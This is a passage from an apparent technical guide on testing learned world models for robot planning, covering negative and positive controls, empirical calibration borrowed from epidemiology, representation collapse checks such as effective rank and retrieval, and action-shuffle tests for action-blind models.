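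Running many controls makes false alarms more likely. Chiang and colleagues ran 18 tests on their two placebo outcomes and adjusted the p-values for that number, which raised the smallest from 0.007 to 0.126. This adjustment reduces false alarms but makes faults easier to miss. On a negative control, missing a fault is the more serious error, because a faulty model or probe may then be put into use, while a false alarm usually requires only a second check. A team that requires every control to pass its own equivalence test does not need the adjustment.

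### Planting a fault to measure power

An equivalence test protects against too little data, but a broken measurement can still pass it. A measurement program that always returned the same position for the box would pass easily, so the test also needs a positive control. The tester modifies a copy of the model so that it predicts a 4-millimetre shift in the box whenever the arm moves left, then runs the full test on the copy. If the copy passes, the test has missed a known effect, and the original model's pass can't be counted as evidence.

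Repeating this with different planted faults estimates the test's power, the chance that it detects a fault of a given size. If the test catches 20 out of 20 independently planted faults, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 86 percent of faults of that kind. Power depends heavily on the number of independent groups. Alve's permutation test detected the larger of two simulated effects in 25 percent of studies with 20 people and in 92.5 percent of studies with 80.

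Epidemiologists plant effects too. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, started with placebo outcomes such as ingrown nails, which neither of two blood thinners should cause. They added simulated cases among the patients taking one of the drugs until the true risk ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4. A study design that didn't adjust for differences between the patients could detect these effects but underestimated all of them, at 1.33, 1.75 and 3.30. For the original outcome, which had a true ratio of 1, it estimated 0.89.

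The extra cases have to resemble real ones. The researchers added them mostly to patients whose records already predicted ingrown nails, because cases added at random would have lacked the confounding that the study had to deal with. Schuemie acknowledges in *Method Validity* that the procedure still does not reproduce every kind of measurement error. A planted fault in a world model has the same weakness, since a constant shift of 4 millimetres is probably easier to detect than a fault the model learned from its training data.

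### Judging an estimate against many controls

When the bias is clearly not negligible, we have to ask whether the real effect stands out from it. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) reproduced published studies of drug side effects, then applied the same designs to drugs that do not cause the condition in question. About 5 percent of these negative controls should have come out significant, but 17 of 34 did for liver injury. For bleeding in the upper digestive tract, 33 of 46 did in each of two designs.

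Their remedy, empirical calibration, uses the controls to measure how far the method tends to err. The researcher runs the analysis on every control and puts the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where no effect is 0. They then fit a normal distribution to the biases, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, after allowing for the random error in each control's estimate. If the real estimate is y and its standard error is τ, the ordinary test uses z = y/τ, and the calibrated test uses

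z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

Suppose the fitted biases have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the real estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. The ordinary z is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million studies. The calibrated z is (0.5 − 0.1)/√(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.4/√0.05, or about 1.8. Its p-value is about 0.07, which is not significant at the usual threshold.

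More data would barely help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Even if the standard error fell to zero, z would rise only to 0.4/0.2 = 2. In a real case reported by Schuemie and colleagues, the antidepressant sertraline appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by 2.2 (p < 0.001), but many drugs that do not cause bleeding appeared to raise the odds by a similar amount or more.

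Calibration assumes that the bias in the real estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. Lipsitch and colleagues would choose each control for the bias it shares with the real comparison. Schuemie replies that nobody can know all the causes of a bias, and that it is safer to use many varied controls, typically 50 to 100, and assume that together they cover the relevant biases. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) reports simulations in which, in most cases, calibrated intervals contained the true effect more often than uncalibrated ones. The gains were small when the controls did not share the bias, and calibration did not reliably move the estimate closer to the truth. Researchers therefore still need to choose controls well, even when they use many. Bots and colleagues add that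 calibration makes researchers more likely to miss real effects.

With a world model, a tester could measure how much the predicted positions of 50 out-of-reach objects change with the arm's action, then check whether the cup's predicted movement is unusual compared with those changes. This would account for general noise in the model's predictions, but not for the confounding in the earlier cup example, which does not affect the other objects.

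### What a strict gate costs

Conover and colleagues measured what happens when researchers keep only the results that pass preset checks. They used 11,716 comparisons of blood pressure drugs on outcomes that neither drug should affect. Of the 95 percent intervals, 15.2 percent excluded "no effect", compared with the roughly 5 percent expected from random error alone. The table shows the effect of each check alone and of all five together.

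| Check | Estimates left | Intervals that exclude no effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.2% |
| Enough data to detect a tenfold difference in risk | 95.9% | 15.7% |
| Small average error on a different set of negative controls | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| Patients analysed resemble the intended population | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Patients on the two drugs have similar medical histories | 42.0% | 11.0% |
| More than half of patients could plausibly have received either drug | 23.8% | 4.7% |
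| All five | 13.9% | 3.9% |

The full set of checks cut false alarms from about 1,780 to about 64. It also discarded about 8,400 estimates whose intervals had correctly included the value for no effect, nearly five for every false alarm removed.

The negative-control check accomplished little by itself, probably because its pass mark was lenient. At the limit it allowed, bias alone could make a true risk ratio of 1 look like anything from 0.54 to 1.85. The most effective check was whether similar patients had received different drugs. The equivalent for a world model is to check whether the recordings contain different actions taken from similar states, which a team can do before training anything.

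Learned models may fail at a different rate from drug comparisons, but a strict pass mark has the same trade-off for both. Conover and colleagues argue that their checks can reduce false positives and false negatives together, because a study that fails them gives no answer instead of a wrong one. This is a good argument for research, where the question can stay open, but a robot must do something in the meantime. If the team falls back on a slower machine that stops whenever a person comes near, rejecting a doubtful safety filter only slows the work. If the robot would otherwise run with no filter, rejecting an imperfect one could make it more dangerous. The team should therefore decide on the fallback when it sets the pass mark.

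Conover and colleagues acknowledge that the drug comparisons also cannot show how many real effects the gate would have hidden, because none of the comparisons had a real effect. To find the equivalent figure for models, a team would have to put models it knows to be sound through the gate and count the rejections.

A gate also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each faulty model has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chances are independent, a team that tries 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one pass. Reserving some controls for the final candidate reduces this risk.

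### When a control fails

Schuemie and colleagues ask what to conclude from the multiple sclerosis study described earlier, in which two of three negative controls were significantly associated with the disease. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if the controls were independent and the study unbiased, two or more of the three would fail less than 1 percent of the time. The original researchers accepted only effects larger than those for the controls, which is a rough form of calibration. The other option is to discard the whole study.

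When a learned model fails a negative control, the team can reject it, repair it or narrow the claim. Repair makes sense when the team can trace the failure to a cause. If a classifier still scores clearly above chance after its labels have been shuffled, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises rechecking how inputs were selected and processed, whether there are duplicate records, and how examples were assigned to groups. Alve found a fault of this kind when shuffled labels gave an average of 0.471 instead of the expected 0.5. Alve had used the real labels to divide people into training and test sets, and had not repeated the division after each shuffle. Repeating it raised the average to about 0.5. The low average had made the real result look more significant than it was.

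A repaired model needs fresh controls, because the old ones have influenced its design. The team should also rerun the positive control, since a repair can make a test pass by reducing the test's sensitivity.

Narrowing the claim is appropriate when a fault affects only some cases. If a world model predicts the effects of pushes well but those of grasps badly, the team can claim only that it is fit for planning pushes, and must prevent the planner from using it for anything else. The narrower claim needs its own test. For example, Alve removed hospital patients from a study that detected depression from wrist movements, in case ward routines explained the result, and then ran a new set of shuffles on the 50 people who remained. The AUROC was 0.927, and none of the 112 shuffles reached it.

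If the team can neither find the cause nor say which cases it affects, it should reject the model for that use. Conover and colleagues take the same position on studies with large errors on their negative controls. They recommend redesigning the study or, if that is impossible, not looking at the main result.

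## Checking that the representation has not collapsed

A collapsed model can pass some negative controls perfectly. For instance, if every image gets the same latent, the prediction for the box beyond the robot arm's reach never changes. Many later tests compare distances between latents, and those distances mean little once the latents have lost the distinctions that matter. The team should therefore check for collapse first.

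### Why training can end in collapse

The risk of collapse is greatest for models that learn their own prediction target. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, encodes the visible part of its input and predicts the latent of a hidden or future part. In many versions, the target comes from a second encoder, a copy of the first whose weights move a fraction of a percent toward the original's after each training step. Training cannot directly adjust the copy to make the target easier to predict, but the copy follows the first encoder, so both can still drift to a constant output.

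*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) works out when collapse happens in a simplified model. Suppose the encoder multiplies its input by a small weight w, the predictor multiplies the result by p, and the target is about w times the same input. If p is 0.5, the prediction is half the target, so training raises w to close the gap. The target then rises too, and the latents grow away from zero. If p is 2, the prediction is twice the target, so training lowers w. This lowers the target too, and both shrink to zero.

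In the full version, each direction in the latent space has its own ratio of growth to decay. Only directions with a ratio above 1 grow away from zero, and their number limits the rank of the representation that emerges early in training. Experiments with more than 800 configurations on tabular data supported the predicted boundary. The same architecture can therefore learn or collapse depending on its initial weights, so a check on one trained version does not show that the next has avoided collapse.

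Ambiguity is a second pressure toward collapse, which Dinh and Vo (2026) studied in text in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*. The missing word in "she drank a cup of ___" could be tea or coffee. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the probability-weighted average of the two latents, and some error always remains. The encoder can remove that error by giving tea and coffee the same latent. When Dinh and Vo trained a JEPA on 100,000 sentences, its latents became nearly parallel and its effective rank degenerated, and the pattern recurred with five separate samples of text. A comparable image model did not collapse. A robot's world model could face similar pressure if its camera cannot show whether a nudged cup will fall, because the encoder could lower the error by representing fallen and standing cups alike.

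Several methods aim to prevent or measure collapse. BYOL, an image-learning method from 2020, uses the slowly updated copy described above. VICReg, from 2022, adds penalties that keep each coordinate of the latent varying and discourage coordinates from duplicating one another. RankMe, from 2023, uses effective rank to choose among trained models. *JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the same network to predict an expert's actions, which becomes harder if the latent loses the positions of objects. The paper reports no complete collapse, but this safeguard protects only distinctions that affect the expert's actions.

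### Four kinds of collapse

| Kind | What the model no longer distinguishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Any input from any other | Every image of the table gets the same latent |
| Low-rank | Inputs that differ outside a few directions | The latent records the arm's height but not the cup's position |
| Within categories | Members of the same category | The latent shows whether the task is pushing or pouring, but not where the cup is |
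| Between actions | The results of different actions | The latent of the present scene is accurate, but a left push and a right push lead to the same prediction |

The last kind of collapse can occur in the predictor alone, so a test of the encoder may miss it. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) calls it counterfactual collapse and notes that it can happen even when the predicted observations look plausible. Two futures can look alike and still differ in something important, such as the position of a hidden object.

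In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) found local failures of this sort in LeWorldModel, a JEPA for robot planning. LeWorldModel's training objective includes a regulariser, an extra term that pushes the latents toward an evenly spread, round cloud. This prevents complete collapse, but it does not determine which situations end up close together.

Zeng and colleagues replayed failed attempts to move a cube from the same simulator state. In one attempt, the chosen plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while another candidate would have left it 1.49 cm away. The fault was in the encoder, which placed the worse outcome closer to the goal even when given images of the actual outcomes. It scored the worse outcome 207 and the better one 345, where lower means closer. In another attempt, the encoder ranked the actual outcomes correctly, scoring the better plan 81 and the worse 227,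 but the predictor reversed the order by forecasting 55 for the better plan and 2.87 for the worse.

On the cube task, the latents put different physical states in the wrong order 45.5 percent of the time, and the predicted results of different actions 14.5 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues added training terms that reduced these error rates to 32.8 and 7.7 percent, and planning success rose from 69.7 to 81.7 percent. On an arm-reaching task, the error rate for physical states also fell, from 47.6 to 33.5 percent, but planning success stayed at about 82 percent. Preserving more distinctions does not help a planner if other faults limit it.

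### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions the latents use. To compute it, a tester collects the latents of many held-out images, subtracts their average, and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose four directions have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes 0.030 to the sum and the other three together contribute 0.138, for a total of 0.168. The effective rank is e^0.168, or about 1.2. If all four shares are 0.25, the sum is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4.

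Dinh and Vo calculate the shares from variances, as above, while De Melo Costa and colleagues use singular values, which for centred latents are proportional to the square roots of the variances. With singular values, the first example has an effective rank of about 2.2 instead of 1.2. A pass mark of 2 would therefore reject the model if the shares came from variances but accept it if they came from singular values, so the team has to state the formula along with the pass mark.

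Effective rank also does not depend on scale, since dividing every latent by 1,000 leaves the shares unchanged. An encoder that gives every image almost the same latent, plus a trace of random noise, can therefore have a high effective rank if the noise is spread evenly. A low rank is also not always a fault. A model of a bead sliding along a straight wire may need only two directions, one for position and one for speed.

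### Collapsing LeWorldModel on purpose

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* includes a positive control for complete collapse. Its authors removed LeWorldModel's regulariser, and the error five model steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ on each of four tasks. Planning success fell on all of them:

| Task | With the regulariser | Without it |
|---|---|---|
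| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom (move between two rooms) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (position a jointed arm) | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% |

Anyone choosing between these models by prediction error would have picked the wrong one every time. The paper treats the comparison as descriptive because most figures come from a single set of 50 attempts, while the healthy Reacher figure comes from five sets. Even so, the smallest gap, 37 successes against 24 on Cube, would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. The single sets do not measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

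The collapsed model still succeeded in nearly half of its attempts on Cube. Some starting positions may be close enough to the goal that almost any movement works. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a planner with no useful information succeeds, and testing a collapsed model is one way to estimate that baseline.

### Why rank needs a probe beside it

Adding a regulariser makes collapse harder to detect from the training loss. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, point out that penalties such as VICReg's tend to settle near a fixed value above zero. The total loss then levels off at about the same value whether or not the encoder has collapsed.

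The collapse check therefore used held-out data. A model fails if its effective rank, computed from the covariance of its latents, is below 2, or if a linear probe for the hidden velocity of a simulated object has an R² below 0.05. R² is the share of the variation in velocity that the probe explains, so a probe that always guesses the average scores about 0.

Two of the paper's baseline models show why the rule includes both rank and probe score. A simple feed-forward network had a reasonable rank but a mean R² of only 0.018, so its latents varied but contained almost nothing about velocity. A recurrent network had a mean R² of 0.193 and failed mainly because of its low rank. In principle, a latent that recorded only velocity would get a perfect probe score with an effective rank of 1, but a planner that also needed the object's position could not use it.

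Radha and Goktas's own model passed under six training schemes with three runs each. One scheme had neither a regulariser nor a slowly updated copy, so a model can avoid collapse without these safeguards. But the rule is deliberately lenient, and a model can pass both parts by a wide margin and still be unable to perform its intended task.

### A collapse that passed both checks

Rabby and Auer (2026) report such a model in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*. They turned each of 57,903 scientific papers into a small graph whose nodes held its claims, method, results, evidence and implications. They then hid the claims, method or results, and trained a JEPA to predict the latent of the hidden part from the rest.

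The standard checks did not indicate collapse. A probe identified which of 488 fields a paper belonged to with an accuracy of 0.871, while always guessing the most common field would have scored below 0.05. The effective rank of the latents was between 18 and 47, out of a possible 128.

Rabby and Auer then tested whether a prediction could pick out the right paper. For each of 4,000 papers, they ranked the corresponding parts of all 57,903 papers by their similarity to the prediction. If r is the rank of the right one among N candidates, the score in bits is

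bits = (1/N) log₂ N! − average of log₂ r

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A model that always ranks the right paper first scores 14.379 bits, and one that always ranks it second scores one bit less. The trained model scored 0.00, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.98. If the fields were equal in size, a ranking based only on the field would have scored about nine bits, so the predictions apparently lacked even the field information the probe had found in the encoder's latents.

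#### Ruling out a hard task or a broken test

A score of zero could also mean that the task is impossible or the scoring code is wrong. Three comparisons on almost the same set of papers, with a maximum of 14.385 bits, excluded both explanations:

| Method | Bits recovered |
|---|---|
| Average of the visible parts' text features, with no training | 14.281 |
| BM25, a standard keyword-search formula | 14.335 |
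| Positive control: a similar predictor trained on fixed text features | 14.220 |

The positive control went through the same masking and scoring as the failed model, so it shows that the test works. But the two models differed in both their input features and parts of their architecture, so the control doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

The effective rank of the predictions was more informative. The candidates had an effective rank of 18.1, but the 4,000 predictions had an effective rank of only 1.9, which measuring the encoder's output alone would not have shown. Of the variation in the trained latents, 99.61 percent separated claims, methods and results from one another, and 0.39 percent separated one paper from another.

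#### Why zero error does not require knowing the paper

The proof starts from the fact that the model learns its own target. Suppose the encoder gives every claim one vector, every method a second and every result a third. The predictor receives a cue identifying which part is hidden, so it can return the matching vector with zero error. An encoder that gives each paper its own vectors can also reach zero error, provided the visible parts determine the hidden one. Both encoders achieve the lowest possible loss, although the first recovers no papers and the second recovers all of them.

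The first solution has three distinct outputs, so the effective rank of its predictions is at most 3, which fits the measured 1.9. A test for complete collapse does not detect it because the outputs are not all the same. Rabby and Auer tried to fix the collapse by rescaling the input features so that differences between papers accounted for 25 times as much of the variation. The effective rank of the inputs rose to 311 out of 384, but retrieval stayed at zero because the model could still reach zero error from the category alone. A VICReg penalty on the targets did not help either.

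The proof shows that this solution is available, but not that training will reach it. In a simulation, the measured division of variance explained 86 percent of the lost information, and the rest is unexplained. Rabby and Auer also found that the pooled latents already had low rank before training, so the training objective may have failed to build up information about individual papers rather than destroyed it.

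#### The repair

The repair had two main parts. Rabby and Auer subtracted each category's average vector from the targets, which removed the easy answer. They also replaced regression with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each prediction to its own target rather than to others in the same training batch. Retrieval rose to 14.377 out of a possible 14.379 bits. When they changed only the loss back to regression, retrieval fell to 0.307 bits, even though the training error reached 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵.

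The change of loss clearly mattered, but the role of the subtraction is less certain. The contrastive loss scored 14.289 bits without the subtraction in the revised pipeline, whereas retrieval had stayed at zero with a contrastive loss in the original pipeline. Other changes between the pipelines, such as the learning-rate schedule, may therefore have contributed.

#### Why the high score said nothing about reasoning

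Rabby and Auer give several reasons why the score does not support the conclusion that the repaired model had learned how methods, results and claims fit together.

An untrained average of the same text features already scored 13.865 bits, or 96.4 percent of the maximum. Different parts of a paper usually share a topic and vocabulary, so matching words and themes is enough to find the right paper. The links between the parts added no information, because every paper has one method linked to one result and the link therefore does not distinguish one paper from another. Rabby and Auer prove that a network passing messages along such links has no information beyond the text features.

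A separate probe was meant to measure something closer to reasoning. Across ten trained versions of the model, its score was not reliably related to retrieval. The version with the worst retrieval, at 11.808 bits, had the best probe score, 0.985.

The final target, whether a piece of evidence supports or challenges a claim, seemed to require more understanding. However, about 26 percent of the challenging evidence was duplicated placeholder text, so a model could score well by recognising filler. A probe reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0000 when the support and challenge links were left in the graph, but its AUROC fell to 0.8535 when they were hidden, no better than measuring how similar the evidence and the claim were.

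All of this comes from a single collection of papers, and Rabby and Auer's version of Graph-JEPA scored 0.686 on one standard benchmark, against the original's published 0.874. So the case cannot show how common this kind of collapse is, but it does show that a high rank and an accurate probe are not enough to rule it out.

A robot model could fail in the same way if its predictions differed between pushing and pouring but not between cup positions. A probe for the task would still score well, and the prediction error could be very small.

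### Stability counts only if different states stay apart

A good world model should make nearly the same prediction when the camera image gets a little noisier. A collapsed model does this perfectly, so stability is meaningful only alongside a test of whether the model separates different inputs. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two tests.

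They start with a recorded sequence of images and a copy with added visual noise. The model rolls both forward under the same actions, and the distance between the two predicted paths is the action-conditioned predictive consistency, or ACPC. Smaller distances mean greater consistency. An and colleagues then compute two summaries:

- **Invariance radius.** They divide each distance by the typical movement of the latent in one step, average over five noisy copies, and take the 90th percentile over 100 recorded sequences. A low radius means that noise rarely changes the predictions much.
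- **Separation rate.** For each recorded sequence, they find a nearby one that ends in a different physical state and roll both forward under the same actions. The separation rate is the share of these pairs whose distance, on the same scale, exceeds the invariance radius by at least a small margin, 0.10.

Suppose the radius is 0.30, and four pairs of different states are 0.35, 0.50, 0.90 and 1.20 apart. Three of the four distances exceed 0.40, so the separation rate is 0.75.

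An and colleagues tested the idea by training LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom task without its regulariser. The median distance between latents fell from about 18 to 0.006, and planning success fell from at least 96 percent to 33.3 percent. The collapsed model had the lowest invariance radius of the four versions tested, 0.048, so it would have looked the most robust on that measure. Its separation rate was 0.066, compared with 0.967 to 0.984 for the versions that had not collapsed.

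The separation rate made less difference among ordinary models. Of 108 trained models, 77 had a radius within the usual limit of 0.3 times that of a model trained without noise, and all 77 also had a separation rate of at least 0.95. The separation rate was mainly useful for catching collapse, which also produces a small radius.

Passing both parts shows only that the model distinguishes the states in the tested pairs. If none of the pairs differ in whether a cup is full, a model that does not distinguish full cups from empty ones could still pass. Consistency also does not imply accuracy, because the clean and noisy predictions can be equally wrong.

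### Running the check

The team should set pass marks before it runs any of these steps, and use recordings that played no part in training.

1. **Measure the held-out rank.** Compute the effective rank of the encoder's latents and, separately, of the predictor's outputs. If the predictions have a rank no higher than the number of tasks or rooms in the data, they may carry only the category. A high rank is not enough to pass the model.

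2. **Compare retrieval with chance.** For each of several hundred starting states, predict the next latent from the recorded action, then rank 1,000 real next latents by their distance from the prediction. The maximum score is about 8.5 bits, and chance is 0. Most candidates should come from the same task as the correct answer, because otherwise a model that knew only the task could score well above chance.

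3. **Run a training-free baseline.** Use fixed image features of the current scene as the query and the same kind of features for the candidates. Consecutive video frames look alike, so this may find the right answer without predicting anything. If it comes close to the maximum, the test is too easy to show that the model has learned how things move. Candidates from similar scenes in which the robot moved differently make it harder.

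4. **Test deliberately collapsed models.** Train one version without its protection against collapse, and make another by replacing each latent and prediction with the average for its task. The first should fail the retrieval test. The second may pass a probe for the task, but it should score at chance when every candidate comes from the same task.

The collapsed models can also reveal a mistake in the scoring code. When all the latents are identical, every candidate ties. If the code breaks ties by list order and the correct answer is always listed first, a collapsed model gets a perfect score. Breaking ties at random fixes this.

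## Checking that a world model uses its actions

A world model can pass every collapse check and still be action-blind, which leaves a planner with no basis for choosing between actions.

### Why recorded data let a model ignore actions

In the simulated task Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Experts in the recordings nearly always move toward the block when they are far from it, so a model can predict their next position without using the action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *AnyGoal* that, in the extreme case where the expert always takes the same action in the same state, a model that ignores its action input and predicts the result of the expert's action has zero error on the recordings. The correct model also has zero error, so minimizing the training loss does not favor it.

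A cart on a track makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Write s for its position, measured from the centre, and a for the distance a controller pushes it. The controller pushes the cart about halfway back to the centre each time, with a little random exploration:

s′ = s + a + noise

a = −0.5s + exploration

Let the position have variance 1, and let the exploration and the noise each have variance 0.01. Substituting the second line into the first gives s′ = 0.5s + exploration + noise, which has variance 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.27. The table compares how well three models predict s′ on these recordings.

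| Model | Prediction of s′ | Error variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | s + a | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Action-blind | 0.5s | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Action-only | −0.92a | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The action-only model, which is the best linear prediction from the action alone, gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. In the recordings, the controller pushes right only when the cart is far to the left, and the cart is usually still left of centre afterwards. The model therefore predicts that pushing right moves the cart left.

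Without the exploration, the true model, the action-blind model and a model that predicts −a would all have the same error. If the exploration had a variance of 0.25, the action-blind model's R² would drop to 0.49 and the true model's would be 0.98. A team can check for this problem before training a world model by measuring how well the state predicts the action in its recordings. For the cart, the state explains 96 percent of the action's variance.

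### The action shuffle

The basic test gives the model someone else's actions:

1. Take held-out recordings and make rollouts as long as the planner will use. Record the error with the true actions.
2. Give each starting state an action sequence from another recording. Keep the state, any past actions the model receives and any random numbers it uses the same.
3. Measure the new predictions against the future that really followed, and record how much the error rises.
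4. Repeat with many different shuffles, and base the confidence interval on whole recordings.
5. Run the test on a model built to ignore its actions, whose error should not change. If a simulator is available, run the test on that too, to see how large a rise a perfect model would show.

The most important choice is where the borrowed actions come from. The next table gives the error variance of the three cart models for different sources.

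| Actions given to the model | True | Action-blind | Action-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded ones | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| From any recording | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| From the same state | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Zero | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

**Any recording.** This shuffle catches the action-blind model, whose error stays at 0.02. It misses the fault in the action-only model, whose error rises tenfold, so a large rise in error does not show that the model has learned the right effect.

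It also exaggerates how much the actions help. The true model's error comes from the difference between two unrelated actions, each with variance 0.26, plus the noise, for a total of 0.53. Most of that rise comes from pushes that make no sense given where the cart is. Using the real actions lowers the error by only 0.01 compared with the action-blind model.

A model might use the actions only to identify the task, such as pushing or pouring. Its error would then rise when the actions came from a different task, but not when they came from another recording of the same task. Shuffling actions between recordings of the same task therefore exposes this shortcut. It does not help with habits that depend on the state, such as always pushing toward the centre, because the controller has these habits throughout the task.

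**Similar states.** If the borrowed action comes from the same position, it differs from the true action only in its exploration. The true model's error then rises from 0.01 to 0.03, which is easy to miss in a small test. But this version can reveal the wrong sign. The action-only model's error falls from 0.048 to 0.030 because it predicts worse with the true action than with another plausible one.

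The match has to be close. If the donor positions typically differ by 0.4, the action-only model's error rises to 0.064 instead of falling, and the warning disappears. Distances in the model's own latent space are a poor way to find matches, because states that the model can't tell apart will appear to match. Matching on the true state from a simulator is better or, if that isn't available, on features from a separate image model.

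### Shuffles measured on real models

Bruce and colleagues used an earlier, similar test in *Genie* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper about a model that turns an image into a playable game. Genie learned from videos without recorded controls, so during training it inferred one of eight action codes for each step from the surrounding frames. To measure controllability, the researchers generated one video from the inferred codes and another from random codes. They scored each video's similarity to the real one using PSNR, which is measured in decibels, and reported the difference between the two scores.

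A large difference shows that the codes affect the video. But Genie inferred each code partly from the frame it then predicted, so a code, unlike a recorded action, could carry information about that frame that had nothing to do with control.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, ran the shuffle with recorded actions on seven models that generate video of a robot arm. They repeated each rollout with the same random noise but actions from another clip. The table shows how much the squared pixel error rose. A rise of 100 percent lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels.

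| Models | Held-out clips like the training data | Clips from other robot setups |
|---|---|---|
| Four with 608 million parameters | 98–102% | 21–26% |
| Three with 64 million parameters | 62–77% | 20–23% |

All seven models use their actions. The two columns are not directly comparable, so we can't conclude from them that the models use their actions less on unfamiliar robots. The borrowed actions could come from any clip on the familiar data, but on the other setups they came from the same task, such as closing a drawer, so they probably resembled the true actions more closely. Rollouts on the other setups were also 29 frames long, compared with nine on the familiar data.

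The percentages also depend on the starting error, which was two to three times as high on the other setups. For the larger models, the error rose by roughly 0.011 to 0.012 on familiar clips and 0.006 to 0.009 on the others. The rise was still smaller on the other setups, but the difference is much smaller in absolute terms than in percentage terms.

Scardecchia and Yang generated video with classifier-free guidance, which compares a prediction made with the action to one made without it and exaggerates the difference. This can make a model react more strongly to both right and wrong actions, so a team should run the shuffle with the same guidance setting it will use in practice.

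*Magic-W0* (2026), a report from Magiclab Robotics, describes a shuffle test on a robot model that predicts the scene while generating its own actions. The model starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. When the researchers swapped the partly refined actions between examples, the error in predicted features of the future scene rose by 73.5 percent at the lowest noise levels. At the highest levels, where little of the action remained, it rose by 8.0 percent, which was within the variation between batches. We would expect this pattern if the action itself caused the effect.

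The same experiment contains a placebo outcome, although the report does not treat it as one. The model outputs a description of the scene's current geometry, which a future action cannot change. The swap moved this output by 0.26 times the typical distance between two different examples, compared with 0.50 for the future scene. Some of the model's reaction to a new action is therefore not a prediction of what the action will do. The current geometry shares internal features with the model's motion predictions, which may explain why it moved. The test covered only 24 moments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

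### Replacing the action with zero

Setting every action to zero is simpler than finding donors. In *ActSWM*, Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this test on world models trained on Minecraft recordings. Each model made two 32-step rollouts from the same starting frames, one with the player's recorded actions and one with all-zero actions. The table shows the cosine similarity, at the end of the rollout, between each prediction and the latent of the real future. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction.

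| Model | Recorded actions | Zero actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, 3 frames of context | 0.239 | 0.244 | −0.005 |
| LeWorldModel, 32 frames | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.001 |
| LeWorldModel, 32 frames, trained on rollouts | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.002 |
| ActSWM | 0.923 | 0.163 | 0.760 |

A longer context and training on rollouts raised LeWorldModel's accuracy from 0.239 to 0.972, but its predictions still hardly depended on the actions. Gan and colleagues call this context collapse. A longer history makes it easier for a model to continue the video without using the player's next action.

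ActSWM's large gap between rollouts with recorded and zero actions is weaker evidence, because training penalized the model whenever the two rollouts had a similarity above 0.7. A model could avoid this penalty by predicting nonsense whenever the actions are zero, without learning what happens when a player stands still.

The planning results are more independent. In 20 attempts at each task, LeWorldModel placed a torch 19 times, mined stone 10 times, and built a pillar 11 times, while ActSWM succeeded 20, 19, and 17 times. The difference is clear for mining and less clear for pillar building. LeWorldModel's successes do not show that it predicted the effects of actions well, because the planner chose from a short list of moves selected for each task. For mining, more than half of the planner's initial draws were "attack while looking down".

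The effect of a zero action also depends on how actions are defined. It keeps the arm still if actions are changes in position, but may send the arm across the table if they are target positions. If the robot rarely stops in the recordings, an all-zero sequence may be so unusual that any model's predictions would get worse. The average recorded action, or a real pause from the recordings, can be a fairer replacement.

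### Trying a fixed set of actions

Nam and colleagues measured action sensitivity, which is how much a prediction changes when the model receives other actions in the same state:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖P(s, a) − P(s, a′)‖

Here P is the model's predicted representation, a is the recorded action, and a′ runs through a fixed set of nine actions. For Push-T, these are no movement and small movements in eight directions. A jointed arm's five motor commands do not correspond to simple directions, so the researchers chose nine commands that moved the hand to points on an evenly spaced grid, rejecting any unlike those in the training data.

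This test doesn't require the true outcome of each action, so a team can run it at every recorded state and map where the model stops responding. An average over the whole dataset could hide those states. Nam and colleagues tested LeWorldModel in four environments and found lower sensitivity where the expert's goal left little choice of action. In one environment, for instance, a robot gripper near the table mostly moves up or down. The pattern is consistent with a model that has partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions.

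Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity to actions is not always a fault. An agent pressed against a wall stays roughly where it is whichever way it pushes, and a good model should predict that. High sensitivity doesn't prove that a model is good either, since the action-only cart model scores 92 percent as high as the true one. Sensitivity scores, like prediction errors, also can't be compared between models.

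### Changing the actor's goal

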